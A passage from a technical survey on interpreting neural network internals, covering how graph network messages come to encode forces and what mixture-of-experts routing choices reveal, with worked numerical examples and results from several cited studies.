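| Springs | 2 | 0.032 | 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.883 ✓ |
| Springs | 3 | 0.036 | 0.995 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.214 ✓ |

The bottleneck worked every time, unlike the standard network, which never worked. Cranmer and colleagues write that the L1 strategy gave the highest correlations, but that strategy failed completely for charged particles, and they don't explain why.

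The failed formulas can look reasonable. For three-dimensional springs, one search on a KL network returned $0.57\Delta y + 0.32\Delta z$, which leaves out the spring's rest length. The table's tick for this case comes from a different search program, so the outcome depends partly on the search.

Prediction accuracy was a poor guide to what the messages contained. On two-dimensional springs, the standard and bottleneck networks had nearly equal average errors, 0.047 and 0.046, but the forces explained 3% of the variation in the standard network's messages and all of it in the bottleneck network's. The KL network's messages matched the forces fairly well, even though its error was much higher, at 1.7.

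The dedicated message variable also made the search for a formula feasible. When Cranmer and colleagues ran symbolic regression directly on data from six particles, they found nothing meaningful. If there are a billion candidate formulas for the message and a billion for the update, searching for both at once involves $10^{18}$ combinations, whereas searching for each separately involves two billion candidates in total.

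### Why the messages have to be forces

Cranmer, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks*, had already sketched a derivation that explains the bottleneck results. Consider one receiving particle in a fixed state, ignoring its mass for now. Let $f_k$ be the force from neighbour $k$, $m_k$ the message from that neighbour, and $U$ the function that turns the summed messages into a prediction. Assume the network predicts perfectly for any number of neighbours.

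1. With one neighbour, the prediction has to equal that neighbour's force, so $U(m_1) = f_1$ and, for a different neighbour, $U(m_2) = f_2$.
2. With both neighbours present, the prediction has to equal the total force, so $U(m_1 + m_2) = f_1 + f_2$.
3. Putting these together gives $U(m_1 + m_2) = U(m_1) + U(m_2)$.
4. A continuous function with this property for all messages is linear, so $U(m) = Am$ for some matrix $A$. Neural networks of this kind are continuous.
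5. Forces can point in any direction, so $A$ must be able to produce every vector in the space. If the messages have as many numbers as the forces, $A$ is square and therefore invertible, and $m_k = A^{-1} f_k$.

For example, suppose a network encodes a force $(f_x, f_y)$ as the message $(f_x + f_y,\ f_x - f_y)$. Forces of (3, 0) and (0, 2) give the messages (3, 3) and (2, −2), which add up to (5, 1). Half the sum of these two numbers is 3 and half their difference is 2, so the receiver recovers the total force, (3, 2).

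If messages encode forces nonlinearly, the receiver can't recover the total force from the sum of the messages. Suppose the forces lie along a line and each message is the cube of the force. Forces of 1 and 2 give messages of 1 and 8, which add up to 9. A single force of about 2.08 also gives 9, so the receiver can't tell whether the total force is 3 or 2.08.

The matrix $A$ can depend on the receiver's state, because both the message function and the update function take that state as input. The derivation therefore allows a different code for every receiver. Cranmer and colleagues fitted one set of weights to all the messages in a simulation and got an $R^2$ near 1 for most bottleneck networks, so these networks used nearly the same code for all receivers, although the derivation doesn't require it.

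### What changes when the assumptions are loosened

If a message has more components than the force, the extra components can contain almost anything. For example, a force $f$ along a line could be sent as the message $(f + g,\ g)$, where $g$ is any quantity, such as 100 times the sender's mass. The receiver gets the total force by subtracting the sum of the second components from the sum of the first, which cancels every $g$. Both components vary mostly with the mass, so the test that Cranmer and colleagues used would find almost no trace of the force. This could explain why the standard networks predicted well with messages that didn't resemble forces.

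A fixed number of neighbours allows a constant offset. Suppose every particle has exactly $n$ neighbours and messages have as many numbers as forces. Assume also that different message sums always lead to different predictions, which no longer follows from the task. Replacing two forces $f$ and $g$ with $f + g$ and 0 leaves the total force unchanged, so the total message can't change either:

$$m(f) + m(g) = m(f + g) + m(0)$$

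So $m(f) - m(0)$ is additive and, as before, linear. Each message is $Tf + c$ for some invertible matrix $T$ and constant $c$, and the receiver subtracts $nc$ from the total. With three neighbours, $T = 1$ and $c = 5$, forces of 1, 2 and −1 give messages of 6, 7 and 4. These add up to 17, and subtracting 15 gives the correct total of 2. If a fourth particle that exerts no force joins them, its message adds 5, and the receiver, still subtracting 15, wrongly gets 7.

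If messages have more numbers than a force requires and the number of neighbours is fixed, the messages need not contain forces. Suppose there are always two neighbours, each with a position $x$ on a line, and each sends $(x, x^2)$. Messages from positions 1 and 3 add up to (4, 10), and no other pair of positions gives the same sum. The receiver can therefore work out both positions and calculate the forces itself. This method fails with three neighbours, because the two sums no longer determine the positions.

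Cranmer and colleagues (2019) called this kind of solution cheating and looked for signs of it. They trained networks with different message sizes on three-dimensional systems of four or six bodies and tested them on systems with other numbers of bodies. On larger systems, the error grew sharply when messages had more than three numbers, and much less when they had two or three. They presumed that the networks with larger messages had divided the force calculation between the message function and the update function. The result fits that explanation, although they did not inspect the larger messages to confirm it.

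When the message has the right number of components, the task determines it up to an invertible matrix and possibly a constant, so the analyst has to choose the coordinates. Calling one number "the horizontal force" is usually wrong, because each number can mix several directions. A longer message also may not mean a stronger force. With the code $(f_x,\ f_x + f_y)$, the force (1, −1) has length 1.41 and its message (1, 0) has length 1. The force (0, 1.2) is weaker, but its message has length 1.2.

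The designer can also make the messages represent energy instead of force by changing what the network does after adding them. Cranmer and colleagues built a second type of network in which each message is one number, and the numbers for all pairs and all particles add up to the energy of the system. The network derives the motion from how this energy changes with the particles' positions and momenta. For the same charged particles as before, symbolic regression found a message of $0.0019\,q_1 q_2/r$, the correct form for electrical energy, plus terms that depended only on the charges. Those terms are constant during the motion and don't affect it, so training doesn't determine them.

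### A replication, and forces that may be accelerations

Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, repeated the experiment with four particles in two dimensions. They added a fifth strategy, pruning, which starts with wide messages and gradually zeroes the numbers that vary least. They say that pruning, unlike the bottleneck, doesn't require knowing the system's dimension in advance. But they describe pruning until the message size matches that dimension, so the experiment doesn't show how to know when to stop if the dimension is unknown.

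The table compares the two studies. The 2020 count covers one message component in each of eight simulations, and the 2026 count covers two components in each of four.

| Strategy | Force laws recovered, 2020 | Force laws recovered, 2026 | Error on springs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 0.24 |
| Bottleneck | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0.16 |
| L1 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 0.20 |
| KL | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 7.29 |
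| Pruning | – | 8 of 8 | 0.23 |

The bottleneck result held up. The KL totals match only by coincidence, since the KL strategy recovered the $1/r$ law but not the $1/r^2$ law in 2020, and the reverse in 2026. The standard network's four successes are also less impressive than they look, because Tan and colleagues counted a formula as correct if it had the right form, even if it included only one direction. Both of the network's spring formulas contained only $\Delta y$, so together they missed half the force.

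Tan and colleagues point out that their formulas for the $1/r$ and $1/r^2$ laws omit the receiver's mass, although the true force is proportional to both masses. A network can send forces and divide their sum by the receiver's mass, or it can send each neighbour's contribution to the acceleration and add these up. Both methods give the same predictions. The formula above from the 2020 study also omits the receiver's mass. The 2019 paper calls $m_2\hat r/r$, where $\hat r$ is the direction, "the true force", but this is the force divided by the receiver's mass. Strictly speaking, many of these messages were therefore accelerations. The derivation allows this because $A$ can depend on the receiver's mass.

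For comparison, Tan and colleagues cite Vafa and colleagues (2025), who trained transformers on planetary motion. The transformers predicted it accurately, but symbolic regression on their predictions gave different force laws for different samples, none of them Newton's. A transformer has no variable reserved for the effect of one planet on another. The two lines of work also differ in their data and methods, so the comparison only suggests that having such a variable explains the different results.

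### A case with no known answer

Cranmer and colleagues knew the forces in the particle simulations, so they could check the messages against them. They also applied the method to a problem without a known formula. Dark matter collects in clumps called halos, and the task was to use nearby halos to predict the density of matter around each one. The data came from one simulation with 215,854 halos, each linked to 71 others on average.

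The L1 network used only one of its 100 message numbers. Symbolic regression found that the message from halo $j$ to halo $i$ had the form

$$\frac{C_4 + M_j}{C_5 + (C_6\, d_{ij})^{C_7}}$$

where $M_j$ is the sender's mass, $d_{ij}$ is the distance, and the $C$s are fitted constants. The full formula had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for one designed by hand.

The hand-designed formula adds up the masses of all halos within a fixed distance. The learned message does nearly the same, because its exponent $C_7$ is about 20. A halo 10% closer than a certain distance contributes 89% of its maximum, while one 10% farther contributes only 13%. The message therefore roughly encodes a halo's mass and whether the halo is close enough to count.

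To test the formula on unfamiliar data, they repeated the procedure without the densest 20% of cases. The formula was slightly less accurate than the network on the cases used for training, with an error of 0.081 compared with 0.063, but much more accurate on the dense cases, with an error of 0.089 compared with 0.142.

### Graphs that the network should ignore

In some tasks, the label does not depend on the graph's edges. A molecule's weight, for instance, depends on its atoms, regardless of how they are bonded. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues tested whether graph networks learn to ignore the graph in such cases.

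In their main test, each graph had 20 nodes, and each node had a random vector of 128 numbers. The label depended only on the sum of these vectors. The researchers linked each pair of nodes with a probability of 0.5. They trained one network on these graphs and another with the same architecture on the same nodes without edges. Accuracy was 94.5% with edges and 97.5% without them, so the edges more than doubled the error rate. The first network could have matched the second by setting its weights for neighbours to zero. Instead, those weights ended up larger than the weights for the node's own state.

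The messages were not meaningless in this experiment, since they contained the neighbours' vectors and the label depended on every node's vector. The harm came from counting some nodes more than others. In a one-layer network without a nonlinear function, with weights $w_1$ for a node's own vector and $w_2$ for its neighbours', the output is

$$w_1 \cdot \sum_i x_i + w_2 \cdot \sum_i d_i x_i$$

where $d_i$ is the number of neighbours of node $i$. Each node's vector counts once for itself and once more for every neighbour that receives it.

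Among the weights that classify all the training examples with a given margin, gradient descent tends towards those with the smallest $|w_1|^2 + |w_2|^2$, which are not the ones that ignore the graph. Suppose every node has 5 neighbours and a single number instead of a vector. The output is $(w_1 + 5w_2)$ times the sum of the numbers. If the margin requires $w_1 + 5w_2 = 26$, ignoring the graph means $w_1 = 26$ and $w_2 = 0$, with squares adding up to 676. Setting $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 5$ gives the same output, but the squares add up to only 26. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues prove that if every node has $r$ neighbours, training leads to $w_2 = r w_1$.

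This is harmless when all nodes have the same number of neighbours. But in a star of 20 nodes, one hub is linked to the other 19. With the weights in the example, the hub's number counts $1 + 5 \times 19 = 96$ times and each outer node's only 6 times. Networks trained on graphs with 5 neighbours per node were 100% accurate on graphs with 10 or 15 per node, but only 75.9% accurate on stars.

On real data, a common type of graph network was less accurate with the original graph than with no graph on six of eleven datasets, although several of the differences were small. Its accuracy in identifying the type of an enzyme was 58.2% with the graph and 64.2% without it. The graph clearly helped on other datasets, such as one for predicting whether a molecule acts against HIV, where it raised the score from 69.5 to 78.2.

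Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also evened out the number of neighbours per node by adding edges between nodes that had few, and labelled the new edges so that the network could distinguish them. This improved the results on all eleven datasets. On one set of proteins, accuracy was 74.1% without a graph, 73.1% with the original graph and 75.5% with the added edges. The original edges may therefore have contained useful information that the network had not used.

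### Why some networks can't switch their neighbours off

Whether a network can exclude information from a node's neighbours depends on its architecture. The networks above have separate weight matrices for a node and its neighbours, so setting the neighbours' matrix to zero removes their contribution. The graph convolutional network, an older and widely used design, applies a single matrix to both. Suppose a node has the value 4, its two neighbours have the value 1, and a layer averages all three before multiplying by a weight. The result is 2 times the weight, the same as if all three nodes had the value 2, so no weight can separate the node's value from its neighbours'. A weight of zero removes the node's own value as well.

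Graph attention networks seem to offer a solution, because they learn how much weight to give each neighbour. A node also attends to itself, so it could give itself a weight near 1 and its neighbours almost nothing. Mustafa and Burkholz (2024), in *GATE*, show that training rarely achieves this in networks with several layers. In the simpler version of the design, the score for the connection from $u$ to $v$ is

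$$e_{uv} = a \cdot \phi\big(W(h_u + h_v)\big)$$

where $W$ is a learned matrix, $a$ is a learned vector and $\phi$ is a function such as ReLU. A softmax over the node itself and its neighbours turns the scores into weights.

Using the same $a$ to score a node's connection to itself and its connections to others causes a problem. Suppose two linked nodes have the values $h_v = 3$ and $h_u = 1$, with $W = 1$ and $a = 2$. The score of $v$ for itself is 12, the score between the two nodes is 8, and the score of $u$ for itself is 4. The weight of $v$ on itself is therefore 0.98, but the weight of $u$ on itself is only 0.02, so its update comes almost entirely from $v$. With a negative $a$, $u$ instead has more weight on itself than on $v$, and $v$ has more weight on $u$ than on itself.

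With more features, a network can get both nodes to ignore each other, but this takes large values in $a$. Mustafa and Burkholz argue that training can't easily reach them. When the training steps are very small, the following quantity stays constant for each feature $i$ of a layer:

$$|W_i|^2 - a_i^2 - |W_i^{\text{next}}|^2$$

Here $W_i$ contains the weights that produce the feature, and $W_i^{\text{next}}$ contains the weights that use it in the next layer. If $a_i$ grows, the other weights have to change as well, and the scale of the output limits how much they can change.

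Their alternative, GATE, uses one vector to score a node's connection to itself and another to score its connections to neighbours. In the example, setting these to 2 and 0 gives the two nodes scores of 12 and 4 for their connections to themselves, and 0 for their connection to each other. Each node's weight on itself is then at least 0.98.

Mustafa and Burkholz tested this on the links of Cora, a network of scientific papers, giving each node one of seven labels at random. Each node's input included its own label, so the task was trivial for any neural network that could ignore the neighbours. The table gives accuracy on new nodes.

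| Layers | Graph attention | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 100% |
| 2 | 52.8% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 32.1% | 99.9% |

Graph attention did well with one layer, as expected from the argument, because no next layer restricts $a$. With more layers, each node mixes in more irrelevant labels. Mustafa and Burkholz also ran the opposite test, with labels that depended only on the neighbours. GATE did better there too, with 89.0% compared with 75.9% in one four-layer setup, so it hadn't learned to ignore the graph every time.

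On the real dataset roman-empire, in which linked nodes usually have different labels, five-layer networks scored 26.1% with graph attention, 65.1% with no graph and 75.6% with GATE. In GATE, the nodes' weights on themselves were mostly close to 1, but the 10-point gain over having no graph suggests that the small remaining weight on neighbours was useful.

The poor result for graph attention comes from a deliberately plain setup. With standard additions such as normalization and skip connections, which add a node's earlier state to its new one, graph attention reached 80.9% on the same dataset. A variant that treats a node's own state separately scored 88.8%, and the corresponding variant of GATE scored 89.8%. Skip connections give a node another way to keep its own information, so a practitioner may be able to solve most of the problem without GATE.

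### Information lost over many steps

Repeated mixing also makes nodes more alike, a problem called over-smoothing. In the earlier example, three nodes in a row have values of 1, 2 and 4. If each node replaces its value with the average of itself and its neighbours, the values become 1.5, 2.33 and 3. After a second step they are 1.92, 2.28 and 2.67, and the gap between the highest and lowest has shrunk from 3 to 0.75. Mustafa and Burkholz see unnecessary mixing as the root cause, which is why GATE benefits from extra layers where graph attention often doesn't.

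Over-squashing is a different problem, which Mustafa and Burkholz trace to work by Alon and Yahav (2021). Messages cross one edge per step, so the number of nodes within reach can grow exponentially with the number of steps, but all their information has to fit into vectors of a fixed size. For example, a tree that splits in two at every step has 1,024 nodes ten steps from the root. If each of those nodes holds one random bit and the root's state consists of 32 numbers of 16 bits, the state can hold at most 512 bits, so the root can't receive all 1,024, however the network is trained.

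A distant node's influence can also fade on the way. In the earlier three-node example, each edge halved the effect of a change. Over ten such edges, the first effect to arrive would be about a thousandth of the original change.

One remedy is to shorten the paths. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues note that Alon and Yahav linked every node to every other in the last layer so that distant nodes could exchange information directly. Their own results on proteins kept improving as they added edges, up to the complete graph. They added the edges to give nodes more even numbers of neighbours, but this also shortened the paths, so either change could have contributed.

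How much a network loses through over-squashing depends on the task. If the root of the tree only has to output how many of the 1,024 end nodes hold a 1, 11 bits are enough to encode the 1,025 possible answers. Each node can add the counts from its two branches and pass on the total.

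## Expert routing: what the choice of an expert says

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router chooses which experts receive a token's state, which is a vector. Either the choice or the state could count as the message. The state would be the same whichever experts received it, so the open question is what the choice adds.

### The choice and the state

The router doesn't pass an expert its scores or any other information about why it selected that expert, because the layer applies the router's weight only after the expert has computed its output.

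For example, suppose the state is a single number $x$, and the router sends positive numbers to expert 1 and negative numbers to expert 2. After training, expert 1 returns its input unchanged and expert 2 reverses the sign, so together they compute the absolute value of $x$. Neither expert checks the sign. If an experimenter sends −3 to expert 1, it returns −3, because nothing in its input indicates that the number went to the wrong expert. The router's choice is like the parent's call of "School!" in Viera's example, which comes at the right moment but doesn't tell the children what time it is.

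OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts per layer and picks 4 for each token. This allows 35,960 combinations, so the choice in each layer can carry up to about 15 bits of information. But the router computes the choice from the state, so apart from adjustments for load, the choice can't contain anything about the token that the state lacks. It adds information only for someone who doesn't have the state, such as an eavesdropper, who can use it as a cue. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, mention security research in which patterns of expert use leak information about users' queries.

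Within the network, the choice of expert matters because it determines which weights process the token. It matters less if the experts differ little or if a different assignment of tokens to experts would have worked just as well.

### Routers that never learn

Fan, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Towards an Empirical Understanding of MoE Design Choices*, tested this by preventing the router from learning. They trained small language models based on GPT-2, with four experts in every layer and two active per token. One model had an ordinary learned router. In another, they froze the router at its random initial values while the rest of the model trained. In a third, they gave the router new random values at every training step. They trained dense models of three sizes for comparison.

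The table gives perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as one choosing between ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The Wikipedia text is in English, German, French and Italian, and OpenWebText is a collection of English web pages.

| Model | Parameters (total / active) | Wikipedia | OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|
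| Learned router | 295M / 182M | 9.91 | 22.63 |
| Frozen random router | 295M / 182M | 9.81 | 22.69 |
| Router re-randomised at every step | 295M / 182M | 11.75 | 26.88 |
| Dense, small | 124M / 124M | 11.82 | 26.20 |
| Dense, medium | 182M / 182M | 10.83 | 24.39 |
| Dense, large | 295M / 295M | 10.07 | 22.70 |

The frozen router did slightly better than the learned one on Wikipedia and slightly worse on OpenWebText. Fan and colleagues could not repeat the runs with different random starts, so these small differences could be due to chance. The re-randomised router's perplexity was 19% higher than the learned router's on both datasets, which is far too large a difference to attribute to chance.

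When the router changes at every step, each expert eventually sees every kind of token, so all four are trained to do the same thing. If two experts are interchangeable, a weighted average of their outputs is the same as the output of one. The layer then does no more than a single network of ordinary size, like the one in the small dense model. Consistent with this, the re-randomised model performed about as well as the small dense model despite using 58 million more parameters per token.

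A frozen router always sends the same state to the same experts, and the rest of the model can adapt to that in two ways. An expert can become good at whatever tokens it receives. The earlier parts of the network can also change the states, which is the explanation Fan and colleagues offer. Suppose a frozen rule sends a token to expert 1 if the first number in its state is larger than the second, and to expert 2 otherwise. A token with the state (0.2, 0.3) goes to expert 2. If training raises its first number by 0.2, it goes to expert 1, even though the router's weights haven't changed. The experiment doesn't show how much each kind of adaptation contributed. The hash function in DeepSeek-V4's first expert layers allows only the first kind, because it ignores the token's state.

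In the lantern game, a frozen router would be like a code that nobody chose but everyone can learn, and a re-randomised router would be like a code that changes every night. The "sender" here includes more than the router, because a frozen router has learned nothing. Any fit between its choices and the task comes from the parts that produce the states and from the experts.

Fan and colleagues also tried routing each text to experts by its language, an assignment that people would find meaningful. On Wikipedia this gave a perplexity of 11.72, compared with 11.61 for a learned router that chose two experts once for the whole text. They were surprised that routing by language gave no advantage. However, if each language had just one expert, the fairer comparison is with a learned router that picks one expert per text, which gave a perplexity of 13.63. Language would then be a rather good basis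 for routing.

### Whether the result holds for larger models

Fan and colleagues warn that their findings may not generalize to larger models. One reason for caution, given by Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) in *MoE Routing Testbed*, is that many routing methods perform alike in small models but not in large ones. They didn't test frozen routers, but they designed a small-scale experiment to make differences between routing methods easier to see.

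The training text came from Wikipedia in eight languages with different scripts, such as Thai, Hebrew and Korean. The model had a single layer with 32 experts and used four per token, so each language could have four experts to itself. The researchers then built a reference router that sent tokens typical of a language to that language's experts and let a learned router handle the rest, such as digits, punctuation and names. This reference router worked best when about half the tokens followed the language rule, and it then beat every learned router they tried. It worked worst when all tokens had to follow the rule.

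In this setting, the assignment of tokens to experts affected the loss, and ordinary training didn't find the best assignment. But when Falke and colleagues trained the same 98 small models on an ordinary mixture of training text, the loss no longer showed which routers had specialised well. Fan and colleagues also measured perplexity on small models, and one of their two datasets is ordinary web text. Learned and frozen routers may therefore have nearly tied partly because perplexity can't detect moderate differences, although it easily detected the damage from re-randomising.

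Falke and colleagues found that the number of texts over which the load is balanced mattered most, while the choice of balancing method made little difference by comparison. If the load has to be even within a single Thai text, the router must spread Thai tokens over all 32 experts. If it only has to be even across 64 texts in eight languages, each group of four experts can handle one language and still get its fair share of tokens. They confirmed the effect in models with 9.6 billion parameters, where balancing over 64 texts gave a clearly lower loss than balancing over 4, even though the experts were equally busy either way.

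### Similar states, similar experts

Researchers use "specialisation" for the observation that different kinds of text tend to go to different experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick argue that this follows from how the model arranges its states and not from anything special about routing. The router's scores are its matrix $W_r$ times the state $h$, so two tokens' scores differ by exactly $W_r(h_i - h_j)$. Let $\Pi$ be the operation that keeps only the directions in which the states vary most. Splitting the difference between the two states into the part that $\Pi$ keeps and the remainder gives the bound

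$$\|W_r h_i - W_r h_j\| \le \|W_r\Pi\|\,\|\Pi(h_i - h_j)\| + \|W_r(I-\Pi)(h_i - h_j)\|$$

The router can stretch any difference in the main directions by at most a factor of $\|W_r\Pi\|$. The last term is small if the states hardly vary in the other directions. Two tokens with similar states therefore get similar scores, and usually the same experts, except when two experts are nearly tied for the last selected spot.

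Tokens with very different states can still get the same expert scores. Suppose there are two experts, and their scores are the first and second numbers in the state. The states (3, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 9) are far apart but get the same scores, 3 and 1. In the middle layers of five models, Wang and colleagues found that pairs of tokens with similar states had similar scores, while pairs with different states could have similar or different scores. They write in their abstract that similarity between states is "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use, but their data show that it isn't necessary.

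The bound applies to any matrix, including a random one that training never changes. This helps explain why a frozen router can work. It sends similar tokens to similar experts from the first step, and its choices reflect any useful structure the states acquire later. But trained routers differ from random ones. When Wang and colleagues shuffled or reversed the words in a text, the routers gave a lower probability to their top expert, which suggests that training had tuned them to the states that normal text produces.

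Load balancing affects which aspects of the state the choice can reflect. Write each token's state as $\mu + \xi_i$, where $\mu$ is what all the tokens share and $\xi_i$ is what sets token $i$ apart. If $w_e$ is the row of the router's matrix for expert $e$, that expert's score is

$$w_e \cdot \mu + w_e \cdot \xi_i$$

Suppose the shared part contributes 5 to expert 1's score and 0 to expert 2's, while the rest of each score varies only between −1 and 1. Every token then goes to expert 1. A balancing loss pushes the shared part's contributions closer together until the rest of the score determines the choice. Wang and colleagues prove, for a simplified balancing loss and small scores, that the shared part must end up contributing about equally to every expert's score and so can't affect the choice.

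They found signs of this in gpt-oss-20b, where the tokens' states become more alike in deeper layers but the router's scores do not after layer 11. They saw no such suppression in two models that balance the load without an extra loss. One of these also used a different training algorithm, and its states did not become more alike with depth, so there was less to suppress.

On this account, the choice of expert mainly reflects how a token differs from the other tokens being balanced. If the balancing covers only one French text at a time, it discourages the router from choosing experts based on the text being French. Falke and colleagues' results with small numbers of texts fit this explanation well.

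### When expert use doesn't follow the topic

If routing follows the states, routing should be as interpretable as the states are. Wang and colleagues report three findings that make them doubt that routing can be interpreted very well.

One of these tests used solutions that 60 language models had written for 30 questions from a mathematics competition. For each solution, the researchers recorded which experts a mixture-of-experts model used and kept the smallest set that covered 80% of the use. They measured the overlap between two sets as the number of shared experts divided by the number that appeared in at least one of them. Averaged over three mixture-of-experts models, the overlap was about 60% both for solutions to the same question by different writers and for solutions to different questions by the same writer. It was much higher when both the question and the writer were the same.

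An overlap of 60% is hard to judge on its own. If each set contained a random three-quarters of all the experts, two sets would share about 56% of the experts and together contain about 94%, which is also an overlap of 60%. The comparison between conditions is more informative, because it shows that who wrote a solution affected expert use about as much as which problem it solved. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that routing is hard to interpret, but it might also mean that routing depends on something easy to interpret, such as a writer's habits of phrasing, and that the mathematical content is the wrong thing to look for.

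Another test compared pairs of prompts, for example two requests to explain different concepts in the same style. While the model processed the prompts, its expert use was almost identical within each pair. Once it began generating its answers, expert use diverged sharply for some pairs and stayed similar for others, with no sign in the prompts of which would happen. An analyst who looks only at prompts can therefore misjudge what the experts do.

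The third finding is that the deeper layers of gpt-oss-20b sent an exam question and a Wikipedia passage about Wimbledon to nearly the same experts. The researchers then kept only the 12 experts per layer that were used most on one handwritten paragraph and removed the other 20. Doing this in the last two layers raised the loss on prompts by less than 10%, whatever the topic, but raised it substantially on the model's own answers. They suggest that this model always starts its answers with the same few tokens, so its last layers are in a similar state while it reads any prompt. Removing the standard chat formatting weakened the effect, which is consistent with this explanation.

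### Experts with several unrelated specialities

Lasy and colleagues, in their work on RouterInterp, think earlier attempts to interpret routing failed because they looked for one topic per expert. Text contains far more fine-grained categories than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle several. Under what they call the domain specialisation hypothesis, an expert handles related categories, such as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures, whereas under the superposed specialisation hypothesis the categories are unrelated.

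They give two reasons to expect a single expert to handle unrelated categories. Related categories would interfere with each other if they shared neurons, but categories that rarely occur together can share them. Load balancing over small batches also forces the router to split a topic among experts, because a batch may contain only a few topics and the load must be spread across all the experts.

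To test the hypotheses, they used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rewrite a state as a combination of a few directions, or features, out of many thousands. Many features respond to something people can recognize. For each expert, the researchers estimated how much removing a feature would lower the expert's score relative to the cut-off for selection, and kept the 20 features that best predicted its use. A language model described each feature, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning.

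| | Clusters containing an expert's 20 features |
|---|---|
| A single coherent domain | 1 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B, layer 15 | 10.8 on average |
| gpt-oss-20b, layer 20 | 11.3 on average |
| Random assignment | about 16.6 |

The value for random assignment is $50\,(1 - 0.98^{20})$, the expected number of different clusters when 20 features each land in one of 50 at random. The experts were less coherent than a single domain but more coherent than a random collection. The value of 1 is a strict standard for a single domain, since anatomy and medical procedures could easily fall into different clusters, and an expert for medicine in general would then score above 1. The descriptions of individual experts are more convincing evidence against single-domain experts. One expert was active on both instructions for C and C++ compilers and herbs and spices, which no broad topic would cover.

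A coarser test by Lasy and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They ran gpt-oss-20b on about 10 million tokens from 16 sources, including computer code, scientific papers and legal texts. Most experts received text from each source at close to its overall share of the data, although a few received far more than that from particular sources. If the experts were divided up by source, an expert for code would receive code at many times its share, and most other experts would receive almost none.

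Lasy and colleagues acknowledge other studies that found experts for particular languages, or small groups of experts that can switch a model's refusals on and off. Those results show that an expert takes part in a task, but they don't show that it does nothing else. The path that delivers tokens to an expert is built in, but a role such as "the Spanish expert" is attributed by analysts. That label can be accurate for Spanish text and still be misleading about most of the expert's work.

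### How well descriptions predict routing

An interpretation is useful if it lets someone predict where tokens will go. Lasy and colleagues had one language model describe each expert, based on examples of the 45 features that mattered most for it. A second model then read the description and judged 100 passages per expert, 15 of which contained tokens that had gone to that expert.

The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of picked passages that were right) with recall (the share of right passages that were picked). Answering "yes" every time would score 0.26.

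| Basis for the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Description based on the expert's strongest effects | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Description based on features | 0.49 | 0.60 |

For gpt-oss-20b, the list of tokens was hardly better than always answering "yes". Descriptions that a language model wrote from plain passages or pairs of neighbouring tokens scored 0.42, so part of the improvement came from having a model write a description, and the rest came from the features. In one version, the feature-based descriptions had an average precision of 0.47 and recall of 0.64. For a typical expert, they would find about 10 of the 15 right passages, along with about 11 wrong ones. People can therefore say something true about when an expert is active, but more than half of their positive predictions would be wrong.

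The features themselves predicted routing better than the descriptions did. A simple classifier that used all of a token's active features scored 0.73 on one layer of gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.30 for a prediction from the token alone. This fits Wang and colleagues' argument. The features are directions in the state, and the router computes its scores from such directions, so a good list of features should nearly reproduce its choices.

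The two groups therefore agree that routing follows the states and that experts don't correspond to simple topics, but they disagree about how much can be understood. Wang and colleagues consider routing at least as hard to understand as the states, which researchers don't yet understand even in dense models. Lasy and colleagues treat sparse autoencoders as partly solving that problem, though their descriptions were worse where the autoencoder reproduced the states badly. The groups also tested different things. A description can predict where the tokens of a given passage will go even if nobody can tell from a prompt which passages the model will write.

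Neither study establishes why particular tokens share an expert. Lasy and colleagues point out that an expert might group tokens that resemble each other or tokens that need the same processing. The difference matters for functional content, which depends on why training kept the assignment. If compiler instructions and spices go to one expert because both need the same operation, the choice stands for that operation, and a list of the expert's topics would not identify it.

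### Better routes that the router doesn't pick

A router's choice of experts can be legible but need not be good. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether other experts would have done better on the same token. They used Qwen3-30B-A3B's correct solutions to difficult mathematics problems. At the last expert layer, where the router picks 8 of 128 experts, they replaced its choice with 32 alternative sets of 8. They drew each set at random from the 32 highest-scoring experts, favouring those with higher scores. For each set, they recorded the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.

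The tokens were grouped by the average probability under the alternative routes: "confident" (above 90%), "ambiguous" (between 50% and 90%), and "fragile" (50% or less).

| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Router's choice is the best of the 33 routes | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Probability of the next token, router's choice | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
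| Probability of the next token, best route | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |

On fragile tokens, the best route raised the probability of the correct continuation by 20.4 percentage points. The router's choice was the best of 33 routes only 0.8% of the time, compared with the 3% expected if all the routes were equally good. The gain on fragile tokens was between 11.8 and 24.9 points in three other models, and it was smaller in the early and middle layers of Qwen3 than in the last layer.

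These figures overstate how bad the router is because the researchers picked the best route after seeing the next token. The imaginary oracle overstated the value of combining agents for the same reason. If the routes' probabilities scattered at random around 40%, the best of 33 would be well above 40%, even though no router could have known which one it would be. The router's choice was among the ten best routes for 36.7% of fragile tokens, slightly more than the 30.3% expected by chance. Its choice seems to be average and rarely the best, probably because the random alternatives vary more in both directions. Yoon and colleagues add that the next token may itself have been a lucky draw, so giving it a higher probability isn't always an improvement.

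Their explanation for the missed routes comes from the training signal. Let $s_j$ be the score of expert $j$, $g_j$ its weight, $E_j$ its output, $h$ the weighted sum of the selected experts' outputs, and $C$ the loss. If expert $j$ is among those selected, then

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_j} = g_j\,\nabla_h C \cdot (E_j - h)$$

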